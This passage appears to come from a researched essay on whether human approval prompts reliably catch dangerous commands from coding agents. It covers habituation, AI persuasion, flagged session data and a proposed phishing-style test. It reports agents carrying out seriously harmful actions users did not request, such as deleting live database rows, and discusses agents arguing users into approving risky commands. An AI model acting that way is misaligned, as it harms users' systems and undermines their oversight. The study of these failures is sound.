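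Many software mistakes are easy to undo because version-control systems keep earlier copies of files, so some quick approvals are reasonable. Being able to undo an action limits the damage from a bad recommendation, but it doesn't necessarily make people less likely to follow one. Visitors to the Hertfordshire house complied more readily with requests they could reverse, so an undo button might even make people approve more. It also can't reverse a data leak, and users have to notice other damage before they can try to undo it.

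Other differences suggest that the rates would be higher at work. About one in 16 of the instructions from the aid in the student flight simulator was wrong. Dangerous commands from a good agent are likely to be much rarer, so a user might approve thousands of safe ones before seeing the first. Laboratory sessions last a few hours at most, but people use coding agents for months, so a habit of approving has far longer to form. An agent can also produce commands faster than anyone can read them, and a developer who examines every one loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

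Agents may also become better at persuasion. The practitioners' agent could argue for only one side, but it was instructed to stay honest. The Commonplace (2026) summarises two large trials in which conversational AI changed what people did. In one, it tripled the share of sponsored products that shoppers chose, and in the other, it increased petition-signing and donations. Simple labels did not cancel the effects. These trials show that persuasion by AI carries over to real choices, but not that it can overcome alarm, because buying a sponsored product is far less alarming than wiping a server. An agent that argued too hard for a strange command might also make its user suspicious.

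Some direct evidence comes from real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

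People with real projects at stake therefore sometimes let such actions through. The 6.3% leaves out the harmful proposals that users rejected and covers only sessions that had already looked suspicious, so it doesn't measure how often users go along with harmful proposals. The comparison between the modes is also uncertain, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

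A company could measure the rate much as it tests staff with fake phishing emails. With employees' general consent, it could occasionally replace the text of a permission prompt in their own projects with a dangerous command, as in the tester study, and make sure that approving it did nothing. If it varied how obvious the danger was and asked people immediately afterwards what they had seen, it could estimate d, f0 and f1 separately. Running the test for months would also show whether people check less as they get used to the agent. But employees who knew they could be tested might read more carefully, so the result would probably understate the rate in a company that runs no such tests.
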